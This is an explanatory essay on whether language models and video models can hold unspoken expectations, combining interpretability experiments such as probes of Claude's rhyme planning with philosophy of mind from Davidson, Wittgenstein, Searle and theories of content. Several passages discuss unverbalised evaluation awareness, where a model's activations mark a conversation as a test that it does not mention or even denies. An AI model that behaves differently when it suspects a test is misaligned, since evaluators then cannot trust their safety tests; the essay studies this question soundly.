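# Attributing unverbalised expectations to learned models

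## What is an unverbalised expectation, and what would it mean to attribute one to a model?

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the model's internal activations already indicate "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes any of the second line.

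An unverbalised expectation is, roughly, an internal state that seems to predict or presume something that no output of the system states. To attribute the expectation to a model is to hold that it belongs to the model, much as a reader's guess about the coming rhyme belongs to the reader. The topic lies between interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks do by examining their inner workings, and the philosophy of mind, where people have long argued about what makes a physical state be about anything. It also matters in practice, because developers who test their models for bad behaviour would like to know whether a model behaved well because something in its internal processing marked the situation as a test.

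### Weights, activations and outputs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does its task well. A language model's first task is to predict text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the standard description, in which the model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes P(next token | all tokens so far), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The model outputs one token, adds it to the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence.

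The activations lie between the input and those probabilities. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers that each layer revises, partly by drawing in information from other tokens. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 64 layers and 5,120 entries in each list. Activations change with every input, whereas weights normally stay fixed after training, so researchers look at activations to find out what a model has encoded about a particular text. The usual tools are a probe, a small separate model that learns to read some property off the activations, and an intervention, a direct change to an activation to see what it alters downstream.

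"Output" covers all the text a model emits, including the reasoning that current models often write before they answer, because anyone with the transcript can read that reasoning without a probe. A model that writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a safety test has verbalised the suspicion, even if it leaves this out of its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that recent Claude models sometimes write such things. The harder cases are those where the suspicion appears in the activations but nowhere in the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues draw the same boundary when they contrast steps the model takes "in its head", meaning during a pass through the layers, with thinking out loud in written reasoning.

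What a model writes about its own workings can also be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation and found parallel pathways, one approximating the sum and another computing its last digit. A model can therefore write a lot about a subject without verbalising the relevant internal state.

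The next-token distribution is a borderline case. It is technically the network's output, because the last layer produces it, but a reader normally sees only one token drawn from it. If "rabbit" had a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.3, a reader who saw "rabbit" would not learn that "habit" was also likely. How researchers treat the distribution depends on their experiment. Rubin and colleagues, for example, never let the model write freely; they take the highest-scoring of nine candidate digits as its answer. The couplet avoids this difficulty because the next token at the line break is "His", and "rabbit" comes six words later. A token's probability also differs from confidence in a claim, and Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that such confidence cannot be reliably inferred from token probabilities.

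### Unreported and unreportable states

A state may go unreported only because nobody asked about it. Nobody asked Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break how the poem would end, and the experiment does not rule out that it would have answered correctly.

Other internal states don't show up in a model's answer even when someone asks about them. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken at the end of a prompt, before the reply began, and the probes could predict roughly how long the reply would be. They then asked the models to estimate the length themselves. Estimates from models trained only to predict text barely correlated with the true lengths, and most of the models with further training for conversation did only slightly better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar gap for confidence. The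 model's written probabilities were overconfident, but probes recovered a well-calibrated signal, one that matches how often the forecasts come true. The paper leaves open whether training could bring the written probabilities into line with the internal signal.

If one of these models fails to report a state in one set-up, that is weak evidence that it cannot report it, because the result depends on the question asked, the stage of training and much else. Rubin and colleagues gave a model nine numbered sentences, added a foreign vector to its activations over one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%, but the model's score fell to 37.7% when they added the vector a few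 layers deeper. An added vector is not an expectation, but the same caution applies to expectations.

A model can say something true about itself without reporting an internal state. If it calls itself "a transformer-based language model", for example, it may only be repeating its training. For a description to count as a report, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the internal state cause it within the network, rather than through text the model has already written. Models may also be unable to report much of their processing. In work from July 2026, Anthropic identified a set of patterns that Claude can put into words and use flexibly across tasks. When researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts.

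### Occurrent and dispositional states

A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although the belief is inactive. Philosophers call such a state dispositional, and one that is active at a given moment occurrent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to neural networks by placing occurrent states in the activations and dispositional states in the weights. The state that points to "rabbit" at this line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore occurrent, while the model's general tendency to settle on rhymes early, if it has one, is dispositional.

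Dispositions go unverbalised nearly all the time, in people too, which is not puzzling. The disputed cases are mostly occurrent, meaning that something appears to be active now and to affect what the model does next, but the model has not expressed it in any text.

A model can be disposed to give some answer when asked without having had an occurrent commitment beforehand, and confusing the two leads to mistakes about timing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study in which a language model had to keep a secret concept during a guessing game. The study treated a later readout of the secret as the belief the model had held all along, and when the readout drifted during the game, it concluded that the belief was changing. But each new question from the user also puts the model into a new state, which alone could make the readout drift even if there was no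 earlier belief to change.

### Four claims

Someone who attributes an unverbalised expectation to a model could be making any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

1. The state carries information. It correlates with some fact, so a person who can read the state will guess the fact better than chance.
2. The state represents that fact. It has content, meaning that it presents something as being the case, and so it can be mistaken.
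3. The state plays the part of an expectation, as distinct from a wish, a plan or a passing supposition.
4. The expectation is the model's own.

Later sections discuss these claims in turn. The differences between them are easy to miss, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from citing evidence for a weaker claim in support of a stronger one.

A network can carry information about its input without any training. Rubin and colleagues ran their test on an untrained network with random weights, and a probe located the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. Nobody would say that this network had a view about which sentence someone had altered.

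Representing something requires more, though machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activation a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) reserves the term for internal states whose function is to encode something and so to drive appropriate behaviour. It also distinguishes the vehicle (here, the list of numbers) from the content (what it stands for). Theories of content differ in detail, but Millière and Buckner find broad agreement that the state must carry the information, that the system must use that information, and that the state must be capable of error.

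A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme at a substantial rate. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the copy at the line break. The possibility of error also distinguishes representation from correlation. If a state represents that the line will end in "rabbit" and the line ends in "habit", the state was wrong, but if the state merely correlates with "rabbit" endings, the same outcome only makes the correlation a little weaker.

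A state with content might still not be an expectation. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and expectations propositional attitudes, meaning stances that a subject takes towards a content. Chalmers points out that if we find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, we still do not know whether the proposition is to kill humans or not to kill them. He adds that even a known proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. The couplet has a milder form of this ambiguity. "Rabbit" at the line break could be a prediction of how the line will end, or a plan to end it that way. It could also be one candidate among several, since Lindsey and colleagues found "habit" active there as well. A model that writes its own text can make its predictions come true, which makes predicting harder to distinguish from planning. Dong and colleagues use the word "planning" on the basis of probes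 alone, but acknowledge that they have not shown whether the states influence what the model writes.

Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which let us discuss such roles without first deciding whether machines have minds. A thermostat could have very simple ones, since it represents the present temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. On this view, a network could have something that works as an expectation even if it doesn't have beliefs in the full human sense.

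An expectation represented in a model may not be the model's own. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which probes for emotion responded to the emotions of any character in the text, including the model. The same could well be true of expectations. A model processing a story in which a detective expects an ambush may need to represent that expectation to continue the story, and a probe that found it would have found the detective's expectation.

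Researchers often ignore these differences in their wording. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell described their probe for true and false statements as extracting a model's internal belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected, as Williams and colleagues recount, that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if it also drives behaviour suited to its content. Similar wording still appears in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method that turns activations into readable descriptions. They write that it surfaced cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, though they acknowledge that the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. Their main evidence is that such descriptions appear more often for test transcripts than for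 real use. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about whether Claude is being tested, but weaker evidence that Claude believes it is.

### Three kinds of case

The evidence comes from three kinds of case. The first is text that a language model has yet to write. The model's activations carry features of that text, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, can change an upcoming rhyme in both small and large models. The second is a model's suspicions about its situation. The main example is unverbalised evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested but does not mention a test in its answer or reasoning. The third is video prediction. Meta's model V-JEPA predicts upcoming frames as internal vectors rather than pixels or words. *Intuitive physics understanding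 emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's prediction error, the distance between what it predicted and what it then encoded, as a measure of "surprise". V-JEPA produces no language, so it has no answers to compare with its internal states, and any case for crediting it with expectations has to rest on how it computes and uses those vectors.

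## Can a state have content if it is never put into words or made conscious?

On some philosophical views, expecting something requires language, so V-JEPA, which has none, cannot expect anything, whatever its vectors do. On others, it requires consciousness, which puts language models in doubt as well. Such views would settle the question before anyone ran an experiment. If an expectation has to meet a condition that networks can't meet, then the state pointing to "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not an expectation, however well it predicts the end of the line.

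### Davidson's argument from language

The best-known argument from language is in Donald Davidson's 1975 essay "Thought and Talk", cited here in its Portuguese edition, *Pensamento e fala* (Davidson, 2013). Davidson argues that a creature can have thoughts, by which he means all the propositional attitudes, only if it can interpret the speech of others. This requirement applies to the creature as a whole, and he allows that a speaker may have thoughts for which they can find no words, or for which no words exist. On his view, a creature can have any number of unverbalised expectations, but only if it understands speech.

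Much of the debate has been about an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't notice the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought that an onlooker who said "he thinks the cat went up that oak" would almost certainly be right, but he denied that the dog had *the thought that* the cat went up the oak. As Davidson understood the distinction, thinking that p requires only an awareness that p, whereas having the thought that p requires an awareness of that awareness. Malcolm held that only the second requires language. Most of the states that interpretability researchers report would, if they are thoughts at all, be of the simpler kind.

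Davidson doubted that the dog believed anything definite. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, but it is unclear whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. "Thought and Talk" has a similar case, in which a dog knows that its master, who is also the president of a bank, is home. A speaker can accept one description and reject the other, which gives an interpreter evidence of what the speaker believes. Davidson says we have no real idea how to decide in the dog's case. He also thought that a creature can have a belief only if it has many related ones. A creature that believes something about a tree, as a tree, presumably believes that trees grow, that they can burn and a good deal else, although he declined to give a fixed list.

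These are reasons to word an attribution carefully. They don't show that the dog has no beliefs, and Davidson himself says they fall short of an argument. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if attitudes and language share some feature, such as definite content, this doesn't show that attitudes need language unless nothing else has the feature. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking requires an inner language of thought but not the ability to speak or understand a public language. The problem of wording still applies to networks. Researchers could describe the state at the line break as "the line will end in 'rabbit'" or as "an animal that rhymes with 'grab it' is coming", and it isn't obvious that either is right.

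Davidson's main argument is a different one. "Thought and Talk" gives one version and a later essay, "Rational Animals", adds the part about surprise. Together they go roughly like this:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise about some things.
3. To be surprised is, among other things, to come to believe that an earlier belief of one's own was false. Surprise therefore requires a belief about a belief.
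4. A belief about a belief requires the concept of belief, which is the concept of a state that can be true or false. So it requires a grasp of the difference between what one believes and what is the case.
5. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp that difference.
6. So only such a creature has propositional attitudes.

Davidson illustrates the steps about surprise with a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The empty pocket might startle someone who had no belief about it. To be surprised, the man has to notice a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now.

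The reason for step 5 comes from Davidson's theory of interpretation. An interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true and must work out both what the speaker means by them and what the speaker believes. Usually the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right, but sometimes the best interpretation has the speaker holding a false sentence true, and the interpreter must count this as an error. Davidson thinks we get the idea of belief from such cases, because it accounts for the difference between what someone holds true and what is true. Without a public standard of truth, which for him comes only with shared speech, nobody would have a use for the idea.

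### Where the argument fails

The first step is fairly safe, and Roskies accepts it as plausible. But "surprise" has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, a system registers a mismatch between what it predicted and what happened, and adjusts. In the thick sense, it also forms the belief that its earlier belief was false. Step 3 is true only of thick surprise, and it is unclear why every believer should be capable of that. A creature might believe there is food behind a rock, find none and look somewhere else. It has replaced one belief about the rock with another, and neither is about its own beliefs. Davidson distinguishes changing one's mind like this from being surprised, but does not show that a creature capable of the first must also be capable of the second.

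Davidson came close to the problem when he discussed a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that the case depends on whether Arthur is surprised, and that if he is, he has beliefs. But Arthur might pace and build a bigger fire whichever sense of "surprised" applies to him.

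Roskies cites experiments to reject the link between surprise and language. Monkeys and infants too young to speak look longer at outcomes that conflict with what they have just seen, and she counts this as surprise (a later section examines the method, which researchers have also adapted for video models). A follower of Davidson could reply that longer looking shows only a mismatch. This reply is fair, but it doesn't resolve the original difficulty, because it doesn't explain why believers need more than this thin kind of surprise.

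Even thin surprise is different from improbability. *What Makes Something Surprising?* points out that readers had no reason to expect its abstract to be exactly 190 words long, yet there is nothing surprising about that length. The distinction matters for language models because information theory defines the "surprisal" of a token as −log P(token), where P(token) is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 possible next tokens. Whichever one comes next has a high surprisal, about 10 bits, even though the model was not expecting any other token in particular. High surprisal therefore does not establish that an expectation failed.

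Steps 4 and 5 depend on what it takes to have the concept of belief, and Roskies considers three answers. The most demanding is that a child has the concept once it can predict that another person will act on a belief the child knows to be false. Children can do this at about age four, by the usual tests. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and we readily credit them with that belief, so believing can't require the demanding concept. Some psychologists think infants pass non-verbal versions of the test. If they are right, the demanding concept doesn't require language either.

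In the weakest sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies argues that infants and many animals do grasp this. An intermediate sense requires the ability to attribute mental states to others. Low-ranking chimpanzees, for instance, go for food when they know that a dominant animal can't see it, though Roskies admits that the evidence is weaker for animals attributing beliefs as such. She thinks the argument that belief requires language seems convincing because readers take "concept of belief" in the weak sense when they agree that every believer has it, and in the strong sense when they agree that it requires language.

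This seems right, although her weak sense requires very little. She suggests that a child who compares a mental image with the scene in front of them, and trusts the scene, has a concept of reality. One might prefer to call this an ability to correct errors. But then Davidson needs an argument that belief requires more than that, and the essays don't supply one. In "Rational Animals" he admits that he does not know how to show that communication is the only source of the contrast between belief and truth.

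Davidson offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can tell the direction of many objects but not how far away they are, because that takes a second vantage point. He thought another speaker provides the second vantage point on the world. Murphy's course notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate the idea with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light one evening, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a mistaken response, which a monkey living alone would never have. Roskies objects that joint action could serve the same purpose without speech, and that a creature must already see its companion as part of an outside world before the companion can help it discover one. The monkey example lends some support to her first point, since the monkeys' screams are signals that hardly amount to a language.

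The argument fails as a proof, but Davidson's warning about explanation still holds. A person who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. They could be justified in saying so and still be wrong. Davidson conceded that animals are harder cases, because their behaviour is far more varied and we often have no better explanation of it. A language model's behaviour is even more varied, so the comparison with a missile doesn't settle much, but it shows that a useful description in terms of expectations can be false.

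### A system that has language

Unlike the dog, a language model has words, so it can't fail Davidson's test simply for lacking them. Millière and Buckner review the evidence that such models learn grammar as well as word frequencies. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model that follows the structure of the sentence should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A large body of such tests suggests that modern models do this. Models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb can still get the agreement right when many words separate the two.

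Davidson's posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004) includes two essays from 1990 about whether computers could think. He argued that the formal rules of a program do not determine what its symbols stand for, though he had no objection to silicon or to artefacts as such. A computer with sensors might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is near and still mean nothing by the sentence, because it has never learned about dogs from dealings with them. Even a builder who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's physics and biology without knowing what it thought.

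In the second of these essays, Davidson also considers a computer that could tell a traveller that an Alitalia flight leaves Turin at 8.30 on Tuesdays. He denies that the computer knows this, because it has no idea what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, he says, we can describe information or strategies as represented in it, but we can't interpret the system as having them.

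Current language models can answer follow-up questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays almost indefinitely, so the gap Davidson pointed to has largely closed. His demand for a history is harder to assess. The word "dog" in a model trained on text does trace back to real dogs, but through the people who wrote about them. Many people think about squid without having encountered one, though they have encountered other animals. Davidson admitted that he could not say exactly what kind of history each kind of thought requires, so his view does not clearly settle the question for language models.

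If a model did meet these demands, his argument would allow the "rabbit" state to be one of its expectations even if the model never mentioned it. The state might still be too cut off from the model's other states to count as a belief, in which case it would be what Stephen Stich called a "subdoxastic state".

### Wittgenstein on expecting

Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a different difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, from about §572 to §586). He allows that expectation is, grammatically, a state, but asks what counts as a criterion for someone's being in it. A man watching a fuse burn towards an explosive is certainly expecting an explosion, even if he is thinking nothing at all or has a jumble of unrelated thoughts. A woman may expect a visitor all day without once thinking of him. In her case, "I'm expecting him" means something like "I'd be surprised if he didn't come". Wittgenstein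 concludes that we shouldn't look for one inner event that occurs whenever somebody expects something, and that an expectation belongs to a situation and arises from it.

He then imagines someone sitting in a room, hoping that a friend will come and bring money, and asks whether one minute of this would still be hope if it were isolated from everything before and after it. The words that went through the person's head would no longer belong to a language, and the institution of money would not exist. He compares this with a coronation. A minute in which somebody puts a gold crown on somebody's head does not have the same meaning in a society where gold is the cheapest metal and people find its shine vulgar.

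The same idea explains a remark that Murphy reports, that a dog can expect its master to beat it but can't expect its master to beat it tomorrow. Nothing the dog does could distinguish tomorrow's beating from a beating in general, whereas a person can do so by consulting a calendar or planning to be out.

If Wittgenstein is right, an activation's numbers, taken apart from their surroundings, could not make it an expectation that the line will end in "rabbit". Few interpretability researchers would disagree, because the same numbers would have different effects in a network with different weights. But Wittgenstein's "surroundings" include more than the rest of the network. They would also include the first line of the couplet, the practice of writing rhymed verse, and whatever would count as the line going wrong.

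His remarks still leave reason to look inside. "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria", he writes, which allows for inner processes and for evidence about them. An intervention at the line break that changes the model's later rhyme connects an inner state with something outside, which a probe reading alone does not do. Readers also disagree about how much the remarks cover. If they concern only how we use the word "expect", a scientist can accept them all and still think that the man's expecting the explosion depends on some particular state of his brain. It is harder to judge whether the word applies to a language model. People learned to use it for creatures that wait, brace themselves and get impatient. A model does none of these things between tokens, although it does choose words that lead up to its rhyme, which is at least a little like preparing.

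### Searle's connection principle

The American philosopher John Searle argued that an unconscious state has content of its own only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He defended this "connection principle" in a 1990 article and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His argument starts from the fact that a thinker always thinks of a thing under some aspect. For example, a man who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle claims that no description of the man's behaviour or neurons settles whether he wants it as water or as H₂O, because the same facts would fit both. Yet while a desire is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts about neurons. Searle concludes that an unconscious brain state can be a desire for water only because it is able to produce a conscious desire for water.

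Searle's view is close to Davidson's puzzle about the oak and the oldest tree in sight. Both philosophers think that something has to fix how a creature thinks of a thing, which Davidson took to be language and Searle took to be consciousness.

Linguists explain how people understand sentences by supposing that they unconsciously follow rules of grammar, and vision scientists suppose that the brain computes depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Nobody can become conscious of these rules or computations, so under Searle's connection principle they are not thoughts of any kind. We can only describe the brain processes involved as if they followed rules, much as we might call a dry lawn thirsty. Searle accepted this consequence, but most cognitive scientists found it hard to believe.

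Cognitive scientists and their philosophical allies usually reply that their explanations need the content. To explain an illusion of depth, a vision scientist says that the visual system has mistakenly represented a flat picture as having depth. If the state had no content, the same neural events would occur, but none of them would be an error. Searle could answer that this is only a figure of speech, like calling a lawn thirsty, and Davidson's missile example shows that a convenient explanation may still be false. But theories of vision predict in detail which pictures will produce which errors, while calling a lawn thirsty yields no comparable predictions.

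Critics also dispute the premise about aspects. A state that leads someone to ask for "water" but is unconnected to anything they know about hydrogen has different causes and effects from a state that is connected to chemistry. If such differences can fix the aspect, consciousness isn't needed to fix it. Researchers can look for these differences directly in a network by changing one state and seeing which others change as a result. Searle denied that causal facts of any sort could fix the aspect, and at this point the two sides are mostly repeating their starting assumptions.

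The phrase "could become conscious" is also a problem. Searle wanted to count a repressed wish as mental even if the person never becomes aware of it, so a state can be mental even if something blocks it from consciousness. But perhaps a surgeon could rewire someone's brain to make them aware of the depth computations. If such rewiring counts, the principle rules out very little, so Searle needs a reason to treat this obstacle differently from repression.

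In masked-priming experiments, psychologists flash a word too briefly for people to notice it, and people then respond faster to a related word. This is good evidence that unconscious states carry meaning. Searle can accept this without giving up his view, because people can be conscious of the word's meaning on other occasions.

### Phenomenal intentionality

A broader family of views is called phenomenal intentionality, where "intentionality" means aboutness. These views hold that the basic kind of content comes from phenomenal character, which is what it is like to see a red square or to have a particular thought. Defenders argue that nothing else makes content definite enough. They say the experience settles whether a perceptual state is about a rabbit or only about the rabbit's visible front surface, which the state's causes may leave open. They also imagine a brain kept alive in a vat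 and stimulated so that its experiences match an ordinary person's. The brain seems to have thoughts much like that person's, though it has never had contact with the things those thoughts are about.

Defenders of the view that content depends on consciousness must account for a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Some deny that this belief has content in the full sense. Others treat it as a readiness to have certain conscious thoughts, which is close to Searle's position. A third group says that unconscious states have content derivatively, because an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. On this last view, which is the most favourable to attributing content to networks, an activation might have content in roughly the way a printed sentence does, even if the network is not conscious of anything.

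In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein set such views aside when they ask whether language models represent the world. They work mainly with theories that explain representation through physical processes, because it is difficult to say whether an AI could have primitive phenomenal properties. This is a sensible way to make progress, but it doesn't refute phenomenal intentionality. If that view is correct, whether an activation has content in the basic sense is as open a question as whether the network is conscious.

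Cognitive scientists usually give this view the same reply they give Searle. Research on perception, memory and language routinely assigns content to states without first deciding which of them are conscious, and its explanations don't seem to suffer. Someone who ties content to consciousness can call this a lesser kind of content, but for many purposes it would be enough. If an unspoken state in a model represents a conversation as a test, can do so wrongly, and changes how the model behaves, developers have reason to care about it whether or not the model has any experience.

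### Different tests, different verdicts

Malcolm's dog fails Davidson's test because it does not understand speech, at least in the sense he required. It can pass Searle's test if dogs are conscious and can be conscious of where a cat has gone. The results may be reversed for Claude. If its use of words meets Davidson's demands about meaning and history, its unverbalised states are candidates for expectations. Its fluency does not help it pass Searle's test, however, and Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. V-JEPA fails Davidson's test, and nobody knows of any conscious state that its vectors could produce.

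Davidson's test also differs from Searle's in that it applies to a whole creature or system, while Searle's applies to individual states, so a system could pass Searle's test with one state and fail it with another. Suppose that a model's activations mark a conversation as an evaluation, but the model doesn't mention this and denies it when asked. Under Davidson's test, an interpreter has to weigh the denial as evidence, but it doesn't disqualify the model from having expectations.

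Testing whether a model could report a state, instead of whether the state could become conscious, would make Searle's test easier to run but would change its principle. A model may report a state correctly without being conscious of anything, and an infant's pain may be conscious even though the infant can't report it. Under the changed test, Anthropic's set of patterns that Claude can put into words would determine which of Claude's states could have content.

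## What makes an internal state about something rather than merely correlated with it?

A barometer's reading falls before a storm, and sailors take this to mean that a storm is coming, even though a barometer has neither language nor consciousness. The philosopher Dennis Stampe discussed this example in 1977. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, so the barometer represents something that is neither a cause nor an effect of its reading.

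A theory of content explains what makes a physical state stand for one thing rather than another, and therefore when the state is mistaken. Expectations are a hard case for such theories. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes what happens in their brain. But at the line break in the couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku has not yet written "rabbit", and never would if someone stopped it there, so the word can't have caused the state that stands for it.

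A toy example helps compare the theories. A small network reads sequences of letters, some of which end in B. Partway through each sequence, one unit in the network is either active or inactive. It is active on 90 of every 100 sequences that go on to end in B, and on 10 of every 100 that do not. The network only reads the sequences, so it does not influence how they end.

During training, half of all sequences ended in B. Out of 200 sequences, the unit was active on 90 of the 100 that ended in B and on 10 of the 100 that did not, so when it was active, the sequence ended in B 90% of the time. In present use, only 5% of sequences end in B. Out of 2,000 sequences, the unit is active on 90 of the 100 that end in B and on 190 of the 1,900 that do not. When it is active, the sequence now ends in B only about 32% of the time (90 out of 280), although nothing inside the network has changed.

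### Information

Fred Dretske developed the best-known informational theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, whether or not anyone looks at them. Under his definition, a state carries the information that p only if p has a probability of 1 given the state and certain background conditions. By that standard, the toy unit never carries the information that B is coming.

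Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of p. By this standard, the unit carries information about B in both settings, since it raises the probability from 50% to 90% in training and from 5% to 32% in present use. The amount of information is commonly measured as mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is what remains once Y is known. Knowing the unit's state removes about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about B in training, and about 0.12 of the 0.29 bits in present use.

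These measures apply equally when B lies in the future. Mutual information is symmetrical, as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*, so the ending carries as much information about the unit as the unit does about the ending. It also doesn't matter if B fails to occur on some occasion. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a single activation has no mutual information with anything. It is informative only as one member of a pattern, given some way of decoding the pattern.

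The difficulty is worse for a kind of event that never happens. Some people expected the world to end in 2012, but none of their internal states could have correlated with the end of the world. On an informational theory, such an expectation has to be made up of parts that do correlate with something, such as ideas of the world and of things ending.

Correlation is very common. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". In the loosest usage it describes, which is fairly common in machine learning, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter usages require that the system could use the information, or that it does use it.

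On the loosest usage, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which leaves no room for mistakes. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system has misrepresented where it is. But as Baker and colleagues note, their visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes the same complaint about language models, arguing that mutual information gives no standard by which a model could be wrong "by its own lights".

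Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of the learning period, and keeps that content even if the correlation later weakens. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats his project as the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, and locates its difficulty in this use of the learning period. Jerry Fodor had put the objection roughly as follows. Suppose a learner acquires a state that responds to dogs, and no fox happens to appear during the lessons. If a fox would have triggered the state, then the state carried information about dogs or foxes all along. The toy unit has a simpler problem, because it was still firing before other letters when training ended.

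### Causes

On Fodor's own causal theory, to a first approximation, a state represents dogs if dogs reliably cause it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the "disjunction problem" he raised for such theories. If a horse in poor light also triggers the state, we want to say that the state has misrepresented a horse as a dog. But a simple causal theory also allows us to say that the state correctly represents a dog-or-horse-in-poor-light.

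Fodor answered that some causal links depend on others. Mules painted to look like zebras may cause thoughts of zebras, but only because zebras do. Zebras would still cause those thoughts if there were no painted mules.

Something earlier in the sequence, say two As in a row, causes the toy unit to fire. B often follows, but it never causes the firing. On a simple causal theory, the unit therefore represents the two As, which makes it a record of the past rather than an expectation of B.

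A defender could appeal to training. The unit responds to two As because training on sequences that ended in B adjusted the network's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein use a similar causal chain, through text about cats, to link a language model's activations to cats. However, training on sequences that did not end in B also adjusted the weights, so the causal chain doesn't single out B.

It may be better to explain separately why a state stands for "rabbit" and why it stands for "rabbit" as *coming*. Encounters with the word could explain the first, but something else would have to explain the second. Suppose one unit fired both when a model read "rabbit" and when it was about to write it. If only the unit's usual causes determined what it represented, the early firing might misrepresent the word as already there. The difference in what the two firings represent must come from how the rest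 of the network uses them.

### Functions

Teleosemantic theories explain content in terms of function, which they explain in terms of history. The function of hearts is to pump blood because natural selection favoured them for pumping, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to content in 1984. Roughly, her view is that the processes that use a state exist because they succeeded in the past, and the state represents the condition that had to hold for them to succeed in those cases.

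An account based on function can explain how a state represents something that hasn't happened yet. If an animal braces itself before a blow, and bracing helped its ancestors only when a blow followed, then the state that triggers the bracing represents a coming blow. The blow doesn't have to cause the state or even arrive, because a thing can have a function it usually fails to perform. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never reach one.

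Karen Neander's version concerns how a state arises. In her best-known example, toads have perceptual states whose function is to respond to small, dark, moving objects, so the states represent those objects. This makes sense for perception, which was her subject. For the toy unit, it gives the same answer as a causal theory, because the unit can respond to two As but not to a B that has not appeared yet.

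In Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics", learning as well as evolution can establish functions. As Harding describes it, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. The toy unit would represent B because its correlation with B helps explain how the network came to predict endings.

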